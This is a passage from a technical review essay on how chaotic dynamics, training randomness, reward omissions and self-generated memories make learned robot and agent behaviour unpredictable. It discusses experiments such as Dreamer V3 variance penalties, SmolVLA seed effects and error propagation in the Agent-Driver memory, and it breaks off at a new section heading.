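To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. Dreamer's internal model includes randomness, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. The modified program predicts three possible futures over 15 steps, calculates how much they vary at each step, and adds that variance to the quantity that training minimises. This trains the policy to collect reward while keeping its predicted futures close together. The table shows the average total reward, out of a possible 1,000, and the largest exponent per step.

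| Task | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 870 | 880 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart: balance | 979 | 970 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart: swing up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker: stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker: walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.140 |
| Walker: run | 646 | 698 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah: run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

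With the penalty, only the point task became stable. In Walker's walk task, a deviation took 66 steps to grow ten-thousandfold instead of 57, which is a small gain. Cheetah's reward fell by 8%, and the exponent for the pole swing-up task rose.

Young and Pugeault also tested the policies with random noise added to every observation. On four of six tasks, the policies trained with the penalty scored significantly better than the original ones. On Walker's standing task and Cheetah's running task, the scores were similar.

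The penalty clearly helped some policies cope with noise, but the change in the exponent did not predict which ones. Swinging up the pole improved under noise even though its exponent had risen by more than half, while Walker's standing task did not improve despite a 61% fall in its exponent. The exponent may have been a poor predictor because it describes tiny disturbances, and the noise in these tests was often large.

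### Rewarding a return to one good run

Two years later, in *GIFT*, the same researchers looked for the cause in the reward function (Young and Pugeault, 2026). The standard reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. If an arm swings differently from one run to the next, the reward gives the policy no direct incentive to correct the difference, which can spread to the rest of the body. They therefore added a second round of training with a reward that covers every observed variable.

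After ordinary training, the policy runs from 128 starting states, and the program keeps the run with the highest total reward as a reference. At each step of the second round, it finds the point on the reference run that is closest to the robot's current observation and takes the next point as the target. The reward is

r = 1 / (1 + (κd)²)

where d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the target, and κ² is 17/3. A perfect match earns 1, while a distance of 1 earns 0.15.

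They measured the exponents from the derivatives of the simulated motion, this time at 100 starting states. For a humanoid trained with SAC to walk, the second round lowered the exponent from 0.19 to 0.0034. A deviation that used to double in under four steps now takes about 200 steps to double, and grows only thirtyfold over a run of 1,000 steps. On five of the six SAC tasks, the new exponent is below 0.01, the threshold at which the jaggedness disappears.

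Rewards also changed little. The humanoid's total for walking rose from 920 to 940, while Walker's for running fell from 759 to 735. Young and Pugeault attribute the humanoid's improvement to fewer falls. In one pair of runs from the same starting position, the original humanoid fell and the retrained one stayed upright. This comparison is the most direct evidence in their work that chaos can lead to a hazard.

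They also say in their summary that the method gave a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh trials, but the largest reduction in their results was about threefold. The exponent for Walker's walk rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change within the margin of error.

The PPO results also show that a policy can have a low exponent and still perform badly. Before the second round, PPO's walking humanoid had an exponent of 0.012, a sixteenth of the SAC humanoid's, but its total reward was 28 out of 1,000. Afterwards, the exponent was 0.005 and the reward was 4.

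Another weakness is that the method depends on a single reference run. Young and Pugeault warn that a robot that starts far from this run may not return to it. The reference is also stored experience, so any flaw in it becomes part of the pattern that later runs return to.

### Out of step without falling

Walkers that are out of step may still be walking well. The lag between them must vary, because a constant lag would give an exponent of zero and the measured exponents were positive. But a gait whose footfalls vary irregularly by a centimetre can have the same exponent as one that ends in a fall. The reward exponent has the same limitation, because a walker whose torso bobs slightly out of time also receives slightly different rewards. Human walking is also irregular and chaotic, according to *Does variability of footfall kinematics correlate with dynamic stability* (2019), but most people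 seldom fall.

A common engineering test for stable walking ignores differences in timing. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats walking as a repeating cycle and records the robot's state once per cycle, for instance whenever a particular foot lands. The gait is stable if small deviations from the usual state at that point die out over successive cycles.

Learned policies can settle into such cycles, so training does not inevitably produce chaos. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018) describes a two-legged robot whose policy only sets the parameters of a gait controller designed by engineers. The robot's steps converged to a regular cycle, and this expert knowledge made its behaviour steadier. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in policies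 with memory that were trained on mazes and video games. Once these policies had adapted to a task, nearby runs converged, while under untrained networks they moved apart.

### How well exponents predict falls

Recovering from a tiny disturbance also differs from surviving a big one. In *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures*, Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of versions of a very simple walking machine, two stiff legs going down a slope. For each version, they found the largest single step up or down it could take and still complete 30 steps. The exponent predicted that limit poorly for walkers with rounded feet. For those with pointed feet, two measures tied to particular phases of the step predicted it better than the exponent did.

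Williams and Martin (2023), in *Predicting fall risk using multiple mechanics-based metrics for a planar biped model*, calculated how many steps a more lifelike simulated biped takes before failing when small random pushes disturb every step. Across 30 combinations of gait and timing of the pushes, the expected number ranged from about four to more than 10^15. None of the 49 measures tested, including 24 Lyapunov exponents, accurately predicted this number on its own. A combination of the other 25 measures did much better. The exponents were hard to estimate from the study's data, so more precise estimates might have been more useful.

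With one of their gaits, at 1.13 metres per second, for example, the biped lasts about 68,000 steps on average if the pushes come just as the front foot lands, but only about four if they come a moment later, when the rear foot leaves the ground.

Instability is still a warning sign in some controllers. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) found that fragile learned controllers had more fixed points with unstable directions than robust ones. A fixed point is a state the controller would stay in if nothing disturbed it, and small departures from that state grow along an unstable direction. The fragile controllers also balanced worse when told to stand still.

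### Real floors and motors

Young and Pugeault obtained all their exponents in simulators, where the same start always gives the same run. On a real robot, friction and damping remove some of the energy from a disturbance, while uneven floors and noisy sensors constantly add new disturbances. Nobody can repeat a run on it exactly, so the practical concern is how often the robot falls under realistic disturbances.

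Such frequencies may be predictable even when single runs are not. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos. Two nearly equal starting values soon lead to unrelated sequences, but over a long time one sequence visits any given range of values as often as the other. They therefore recommend that a learning program predict the whole distribution of possible rewards. If one of two almost identical starts succeeds and the other fails, the average reward describes neither outcome.

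They prove that this distribution changes only gradually with the starting state, provided that the distributions of next states after one step are not much further apart than the states they came from. With γ = 0.99, the distributions can be at most about 1.01 times as far apart as those states. They accept that a fully deterministic chaotic system violates this condition, but argue that the noise in most practical systems makes the condition reasonable.

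That argument is too optimistic, because adding noise that averages to zero to the next state does not change the distance between the two average next states. The theorem's measure of distance is never smaller than the distance between those averages, so this kind of noise cannot make the condition hold. Over many steps, noise may still weaken the influence of the starting state, but the theorem does not prove that this happens for a walking robot.

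The experiments also covered only four small chaotic systems, none of them a robot. The advantage of predicting the whole distribution rather than only the average was clearer in the two simulated fluid flows, where the policy could not suppress the chaos. PPO, which chooses its actions partly at random during training, learned about five times faster than either method on all four systems, and neither method reached a higher reward than PPO on three of them.

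## Training runs that begin alike and end apart

The simulated walkers moved apart while their policies stayed fixed. Training also repeats one step many times. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over thousands of steps, a tiny difference can grow, so two runs on the same stored experience can produce different policies.

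### One changed weight

Ordinary training runs differ in several ways, including their starting weights, the order of the examples and even rounding in the hardware. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all these differences. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies and slightly altered one. Then they trained both to the end on the same examples in the same order, so only the alteration could make the results differ.

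Their main test used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their size was enough to separate the copies, and so was changing a single weight. The same disturbances had a much smaller effect when the team applied them 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a disturbance of about 10% of the weights' initial size had a measurable effect.

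Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks in four ways:

- They measured the distance between the two sets of weights.
- They blended the two sets in varying proportions and tested each blend. If the blends make much larger errors than either network, a "loss barrier" separates the two.
- They measured the barrier again after reordering the neurons of one network, because neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network calculates.
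- They compared the signals inside the two networks when both processed the same images.

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, even though networks in these tests reach similar accuracy.

Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so a single Lyapunov exponent does not describe the process. Exponential growth may still occur over short stretches. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that Lyapunov exponents measured over short stretches were positive from almost every starting point when one network was trained at its fastest learning rate (the size of each training step), meaning the rate that trained it in the least time.

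Most large robot policies begin as networks already trained on other data, so the results for fine-tuning matter more here. Fine-tuning was generally much more stable than training from random weights, but more pre-training did not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of five language tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable in some cases after longer pre-training.

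These experiments show that similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar behaviour, although none of the networks controlled a robot, and a barrier between two networks does not show that either one acts dangerously. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a disturbance of 0.00001 at training step 2,000 changed a language model's answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physical tasks, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Each question has two options, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed no answers.

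### Small changes in weights, large changes in walking

In a robot, small differences between training runs can grow again after training, because the policy runs in a closed loop, where each action affects what the policy sees next. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained policies to copy an expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. To make the problem as easy as they could, they used 1,000 noise-free demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The copying error fell smoothly during training, but the reward for a whole walk fluctuated sharply, sometimes from one training step to the next.

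The team then took a policy that walked well and moved its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The resulting policies had nearly identical weights and copying errors but earned very different rewards. Fresh demonstrations at every training step did not remove these swings in reward, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which adds some randomness to the weights, and the closed loop multiplied the resulting errors in the actions.

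Larger batches and a falling learning rate reduced the swings. Using a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones also reduced them and took very little extra computation.

### Four arms that learned from the same demonstrations

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run. Peter Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that differences between seeds can distort comparisons of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Recent tests on a real robot arm illustrate such a difference.

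Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of policy, including the small vision-language-action model SmolVLA, to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of SmolVLA started from the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same 200 demonstrations. They differed only in their random seed, which affected the order of the examples and the random noise in training. Each copy had ten test runs. The four copies moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 runs and completed the task in 1, 3, 4 and 7. Once the arm had started moving, the copies succeeded about equally often.

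The likely source is a pause at the start of the demonstrations, where the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Evidence for this comes from another method, Diffusion Policy, which failed to start in 106 of 110 runs, but in only 15 of 150 after Cowling cut the pause from the recordings. Cowling suggests that the seed mainly determines how strongly a SmolVLA policy learns the pause.

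Tests on recorded data did not reveal the problem. In a follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling compared the four copies' actions with those in 25 demonstrations kept out of training. The copies' errors differed by only about 1%. The recordings had no examples of an arm that never starts moving, because the human operator always moved eventually.

Ten runs per policy is a small sample. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, the number of successes differed by two on average. That variation could explain many of the smaller gaps in the study, but not the gap between 2 and 10 starts. Two other methods, ACT and π0.5, showed no clear effect of the seed. The experiment shows unpredictability but not danger, because an arm that stays still is fairly safe.

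Simulations provide further evidence that seeds often matter little. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), the success rates of four versions of a policy for many household tasks had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points across three seeds. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), policies for inserting a rod succeeded in 2.5 to 12.5% of trials after one round of training, depending on the seed, but in 95 to 97.5% after six. These success rates do not show whether the policies use the same movements or fail in the same way.

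Policies trained with different random seeds can move very differently. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated arms to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the arm learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on the real robot, where it required very precise timing. The team therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions in simulation and chose the one that succeeded most often. They report that this test correlated well with performance on the real robot, but they give no figures for the correlation.

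### When the policy collects its own data

In imitation learning, the recordings usually stay the same throughout training. If θ(k) stands for the policy's weights after k rounds, D for the data and T for the training procedure, then

θ(k+1) = T( θ(k), D )

In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions produce the data:

θ(k+1) = T( θ(k), D(θ(k)) )

When a robot learns from experience it collects itself, its weights affect the next update both directly and through the data, just as a running robot's state affects its next state both directly and through the action the policy chooses. A slightly different policy visits different places and collects different experience, which makes the next policy more different still. Kwok and colleagues gave both copies of the network identical examples, so their experiments exclude this source of divergence.

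A bad update can spoil the data for later updates. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly but sharply raised the learning rate while training a simulated runner. Training with PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 remained stable. One plausible reason is that SAC and TD3 reuse stored trials, including some from before the bad update, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

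Stored experience can also hold training back. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 records, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those records alone. The robot's learning did not recover, even with almost a million more records. This was an extreme test, but the team found a similar problem with just nine updates per step. When they gave the failed robot's records to a fresh network, it learned quickly, so the fault lay in the network that had trained on them from the beginning, not in the records.

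Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights from time to time while keeping the records. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, point out that this leaves old records with an advantage. If a program draws b records at random after every step, it draws the record from step t, over a run of N steps, an average of

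b · ( 1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N )

times. With b = 2,560, a value from their tests, and a million steps, the program uses the very first record about 37,000 times and a record from the halfway point about 1,800 times. The earliest experience comes from the least competent policy, so a robot's clumsiest movements get the most repetition.

Kang and colleagues made old records less likely to be drawn and added new layers to the network during training. Compared with resets alone, this raised the final score by 53% for a walking humanoid and by 27% for a running cheetah. The cause of the original problem is less certain than its name suggests. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, later researchers attribute it to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding, rather than to early data as such. The success of the fresh network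 is compatible with both explanations. (Robots that look up past tasks in a memory outside the network can also feed on their own records, without any change in the weights.)

### A training objective without a slope

Many reinforcement-learning programs treat the expected total reward as a landscape over the policy's weights. They estimate the slope at the current weights and take a step uphill. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* gives a condition under which this landscape can be so jagged that it has no slope:

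λ > −ln γ

As with small changes in a walker's starting state, λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. For γ = 0.99, the threshold for λ is again about 0.01 per step. At this threshold, a deviation doubles every 69 steps and the weight of a reward halves every 69 steps, so the two effects cancel. Above it, deviations grow faster than the weight of later rewards shrinks.

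With an exponent of 0.02, for example, a change in the weights that is a hundred times smaller may still change the total reward by a tenth as much. The ratio of the reward change to the weight change is then ten times larger, and it keeps rising as the steps get smaller, so it never converges to a slope.

A lower discount factor raises the threshold. With γ = 0.9 it is about 0.105, but a reward 44 steps ahead then counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. At 50 steps a second, a fall one second after the action that caused it would barely count against that action in training.

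The condition permits a jagged landscape but does not guarantee one. If every state earns the same reward, the landscape is flat however chaotic the motion is. In tests with random, untrained policies, the landscape for a simple pendulum was smooth. For a one-legged hopper it was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, rougher at 0.9 and without any usable slope at 0.99. The theorem also assumes runs that never end; with runs of limited length in a smooth simulator, the landscape always has a slope, though it can be extremely steep. Young and Pugeault's Walker policies learned to walk well despite exponents far above the threshold, so chaotic motion does not make learning impossible.

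### What a reward leaves out

An omission in the reward function can shape a reflex. Suppose a fallen humanoid earns 1 point for every step it spends upright and nothing otherwise, with 50 steps a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Flinging its limbs gets it upright in one second, for a discounted total of 60.5 points, while rising carefully takes three seconds and earns 22.1. Because the reward is the same whether or not a swinging arm hits someone's face, training favours the violent method.

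The designer could subtract a penalty for violent movement. The violent method would still score higher with a total penalty of 38 points, but the careful method would score higher with 39. Real training can also find movements between these two extremes, so the switch is rarely this abrupt, but a small change in one number can still alter which reflex a robot learns.

An accident in early 2026 may be an example of such an omission. Futurism describes footage of a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, losing its balance while performing for a crowd. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. As the robot hit the ground, it thrashed its limbs and struck him on the nose, making it bleed. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), reports that the G1 weighs about 32 kg and that its joints produce over 100 newton-metres of torque. At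 the end of a half-metre limb, that torque gives a steady push equal to the weight of about 20 kg, and a limb already in motion can hit harder.

Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, shared the footage on 18 February. He wrote that Unitree's reinforcement learning trains the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Futurism considers this plausible because G1s in other videos often thrash after falling. Ta Nea repeats Chen's post without adding evidence about the cause. Neither outlet cites a statement from Unitree or any details of the reward function, so Chen's explanation is unconfirmed.

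Other explanations also fit the footage. The robot may still have been trying to keep its balance, or the man's grip may have put it in a position that never came up in training. A manufacturer would also be unlikely to overlook a penalty on violent movement. Yin and colleagues' reward for their robot arm has separate penalties for large or abrupt actions and for unsafe states, and they also limit the torque on the real machine. Testing Chen's explanation would require training the G1's controller twice, with and without a penalty on violent movement, and making both versions fall in the same way.

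## A driving agent that learns from its own mistakes

Some agents learn from experience without further training. They keep records of past tasks outside the network, look up those most similar to the current situation and use them as examples. If an agent follows a bad record and then saves what it did, the mistake becomes a new record in memory. As in reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own data, but here a single saved mistake can affect the next task.

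### Looking up a past case

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stored material: plain records of what happened, records that an agent has reviewed and corrected, and general lessons drawn from many tasks. In each case, a language model receives its standing instructions, the current observation and whatever the search has retrieved, then chooses an action.

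Agent-Driver, which Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, applies this idea to cars. Detection, prediction and map software describes the surroundings in text. The agent looks up traffic rules and the most similar past driving scenario, along with the decision that followed it. To find that scenario, a program turns the current situation into a list of numbers and picks out the few records whose stored lists are closest to it, and a language model ranks those records by relevance. A language model then writes a path for the car as a list of points, and a separate function checks the path for collisions.

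Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when such a memory fills up with the agent's own results. They simplified the search so that the agent always received the single record closest to the car's motion, goal and recent path. Picking only one record creates an implicit threshold, so if two records are almost equally close, a slight difference in speed can determine which path the agent copies.

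### Two thousand recorded cases

The cases came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The memory started with 180 records of human driving, and the agent then worked through 2,000 other cases. In each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, proposed a path for the next three seconds. A path counted as a success if its average distance from the human driver's path was below 2.5 metres. The team compared four rules for adding results to the memory.

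| What the program stored | Success | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40.53% | 180 |
| Every result | 32.48% | 2,125 |
| Results that a language model approved | 37.03% | 1,161 |
| Results within 2.5 metres of the human path | 50.94% | 1,178 |

The agent had about 160 fewer successes when it stored everything than when it learned nothing. Memory size does not explain the differences, because the two filters left almost the same number of records but produced success rates 14 percentage points apart.

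The language-model filter had to check that each path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. Only about 741 of the 2,000 paths succeeded by the 2.5-metre standard, but the filter approved 981. At least 240 of the stored paths, nearly a quarter, were therefore failures.

The strict filter stands in for a human reviewer, but it compares each path with the recorded path of a human driver, which isn't available when a car drives itself. The filter also uses the same measure as the final score, which gives it an advantage over the language model. Its 50.94% is best read as an estimate of the result with a very reliable reviewer.

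### How one bad path spreads

The more closely a new situation matched the retrieved record, the more closely the agent's path matched the stored one. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. As a memory grows, close matches become more common, so the agent copies stored paths more closely. With the strict filter, the agent had a high success rate on close matches, but when the program stored everything, the rate stayed low even on those.

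An error can pass through such a memory. In a made-up example, the agent repeats 90% of the error in the path it retrieves and adds 0.3 metres of its own in the same direction.

1. **Storage:** On a right-hand bend, the agent proposes a path that runs 1 metre too close to the kerb. The program saves the path with a description of the bend.
2. **Retrieval:** A few hundred cases later, the car approaches a similar bend, and the search returns this record as the closest match.
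3. **Copying:** The language model adapts the stored path. The new one runs 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.2 metres too close to the kerb.
4. **Storage again:** The program saves this path too. The memory now has two records with the same fault, so the search is more likely to return one of them at the next similar bend.

If e(k) is the error after k copies, then

e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k) + 0.3

The next copy is off by 1.38 metres, and the error approaches 3 metres with further copies. It passes 2.5 metres only at the fourteenth copy, so even the strict filter would store the first thirteen. The error would shrink to 0.6 metres if the agent repeated only half of each error, and would grow without limit if it repeated 110%. Xiong and colleagues did not measure this fraction, so we can't tell from their results which case applies to Agent-Driver.

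To measure the combined effect of errors in memory, the researchers reran each storage rule with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the human drivers' paths. The agent succeeded more often with the human paths from the start. The gap widened during the run when the program stored everything or used the language model as a filter. With the strict filter, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 cases the agent's own paths were slightly better examples than the human ones. The widening gap is good evidence that errors fed back through storage, because the two versions differed only in the quality of the stored paths.

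In another test, the team added random noise to the 180 starting paths and ran the first 500 cases. Performance dropped quickly, even when the program stored nothing new. That version could not add new errors to its memory, so the drop must have come from copying the noisy paths directly. The noise had a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, which is almost as large as the permitted error. The test therefore does not show whether a tiny flaw in the starting memory would matter.

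### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for removing records. In one version, after every 300 cases, the program deleted the records the agent had used no more than once in that period. With the strict filter, this shrank the memory from 1,178 records to 467, and the success rate was 50.94%.

A second rule deleted a record once the agent had used it at least five times with an average error above 5 metres. The success rate rose to 51.81%, a gain of only 17 cases in 2,000. Using both rules left 323 records and a success rate of 49.81%. The second rule helped more in an agent that writes code to search medical records, where it raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%.

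Deleting records lowered performance when the language model judged which ones had been useful. Agent-Driver's success rate fell from 37.04% to 34.02%, and the accuracy of an agent that detects attacks on computer networks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. An unreliable judge lets bad records in and throws good ones out. Even a correct deletion doesn't remove copies the agent has already made. In the example of the bend, all the copies of the original path would stay in memory.

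### What the recorded drives leave out

In these experiments, each stored result could influence later ones, but no car moved, so an error could not put the car in a worse position. The experiments therefore did not test how errors in memory combine with driving errors that grow as the car moves.

Path error is also a poor measure of danger. A path that runs 2.4 metres too far to the left counts as a success, although it could put the car partly in the next lane. A car that brakes early because a ball has rolled into the road may end up far behind where the human driver was and count as a failure. Xiong and colleagues did not report collisions.

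The paper reports similar trends with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only for the fixed memory and the strict filter. Neither model was tested with the harmful rule of storing everything. The paper also gives no range of results over repeated runs, which would be useful because an early result can influence many later ones.

### Nineteen lines out of 877

Newer models can also do worse with a memory than without one, even if it contains only successes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. For each task, the agent received ten records of successful attempts at similar tasks. The success rate of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, fell from 72.4% without these records to 20.1% with them, and that of the newer gpt-5.4-mini fell from 78.4% to 59.7%.

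The main problem was that some commands in the records were in an older format. When the team converted these to the current format, which changed 19 of 877 lines, the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20.1% to 82.1%, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-72B rose from 69.4% to 88.1%. Shortening the records alone helped the smaller model very little.

The two sets of records were about 98% identical, so this is a clear case of a small difference in stored experience having a large effect on behaviour. It is an example of branching at a threshold, because a command in the wrong format fails even if the plan behind it is sensible. The results were mild, mostly unfinished chores. A robot that copied an old speed limit or an outdated unit of force could do more harm, but the study did not test this.

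### When an error becomes a general lesson

Many agents keep whole records and also summarise them into short lessons, which are easier to search and apply to more situations. But a record usually shows only whether a task succeeded, so the program that writes the lesson has to rely on a guess about which of the many actions mattered.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe a lesson that went wrong in this way. According to the lesson, a task of examining an object under a lamp was complete once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The record from which the lesson was drawn contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could solve without memory. Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model that compared the runs traced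 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In 20% of all 355 failures, the stored item itself was wrong.

The other 48% had no clear link to memory, and chance explains part of them. When the team reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had solved in most earlier runs. With lessons in memory, it failed 6.5% of them. When the lessons were linked to their original records, which the agent could consult when in doubt, it failed 4.5%. In these tests, a good memory prevented more failures than it caused.

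A wrong lesson may also return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the process *error reproduction*. An agent follows a wrong lesson, and the program saves a record of what the agent did. Later, the program summarises that record and writes the same wrong lesson again. This can happen even if someone has deleted the original lesson, because the record is still there.

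Wang and colleagues write the chance of this happening in one round of summarising as a product of three probabilities:

q · r · a

Here q is the chance that the records include one influenced by a flawed lesson, r is the chance that the new lesson is then flawed too, and a is the chance that such a lesson is saved to permanent memory. With q = 0.5, r = 0.4 and a = 0.5, one round in ten would add a flawed lesson derived from an earlier flawed one. The value of a is zero for a program that never saves lessons.

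The team's own design keeps the full records, writes guidance for a single task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance. The team compared it with three other memory designs in text simulations of household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping and school science. Three language models with fixed weights each went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the team froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows average success after the last round across all nine combinations of model and task type.

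| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full records only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Full records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Full records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote the same kind of guidance but either saved or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four settings. For Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it saved the guidance. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

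These results are a good reason to be wary of permanent lessons, but they do not prove that errors in old lessons led to errors in new ones. Saved lessons could also do harm because the search returns them for the wrong tasks. To look for inherited errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because their lessons are both related to one another and associated with failure. The team accepts that the comparison does not establish a cause.

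In another experiment, an agent attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps with correct instructions, deliberately wrong instructions or none. It succeeded in 40% of tasks with the correct instructions, 23% with none and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong instructions and none was only about one task, which is too small to draw a conclusion from.

Screening lessons had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 check each new lesson raised the success rate of the lessons-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the approved lessons to the design with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that look correct to a language model can still make an agent worse.

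### One false statement in a conversation

Lorenz accidentally compared two histories that at first differed only by one small error. None of the experiments above does this, but Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did it with chatbots in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations and, at one point in each, inserted either a correct reply or a nearly identical one with a single false statement. They then let the versions continue separately.

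The influence of the false statement generally faded as the conversation went on. It sometimes disappeared from ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, while correcting only the questions that had followed from the false reply removed 27.5%. Doing both removed 98.3%.

A single stored error, then, need not grow. This is consistent with Agent-Driver's decline, because the agent kept adding new errors to its memory when the program stored everything. In the example of the bend, too, the error persists because each copy adds another 0.3 metres; without those additions, it would shrink by a tenth with every copy. However, a chatbot has many chances to move on to something else during a conversation, while a robot that does the same job every day may retrieve the same record every time.

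### Testing a skill before storing it

A robot can also try out what it has learned before keeping it. In *Teach and Grow*, a new or revised behaviour enters the robot's library of skills only after it has worked in scenes not used in teaching. Its library entry includes where the behaviour applies, how to check that it worked and what the robot may do if it did not. If the trials go badly, the agent repairs the behaviour or narrows the situations in which the robot may use it.

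The tests of this library were small and all in simulation. From three demonstrations, the agent derived one behaviour for picking up a can of soup and another for releasing it. Together they succeeded from all three new starting positions, and did so again after the program had saved and reloaded the behaviours. With only three trials, the true success rate could be as low as 44%. From three positions further away, the robot detected that an expected effect had not occurred and stopped, as a safe system should outside its range.

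Adding these two behaviours to a library of six raised success on two related tasks from zero to four out of six attempts. In a separate series, the robot failed all eight attempts. Two attempts failed before the robot had planned a movement, four because of path or calibration problems, and two when the gripper closed.

None of these tests compares skill libraries with and without the validation step, so they don't show how many bad skills it keeps out. The step also doesn't cover a separate memory of explanations for past failures, which the agent retrieves as guidance for later tasks. People can inspect and edit these explanations, but *Teach and Grow* describes no trial that an explanation must pass before the agent uses it. A wrong explanation could mislead the agent just as the lesson about the lamp did.

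*BetaMem* (2026) describes a test for the rules that govern an agent's memory, such as what to keep and when a record is out of date. Before the agent adopts a changed rule, a program replays old observations in order and checks the results. At each point, the rule can use only what the agent knew then. The test is safe because no robot has to move, but it cannot show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

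Even a correct record is useful only if the agent follows it. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analysed 400 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini and found that misuse of memory was the main cause in three of four groups of tasks. Typically, the agent went to an object's old location or ignored a correction it had already learned. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that had to put three pens in a holder. One of its stored lessons was that a pen overlapping the holder in the camera image may not be inside it. The agent read the lesson and still reported that all three pens were in the holder, but the attempt scored only 66.7.

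## A household robot with a catalogue of hazards

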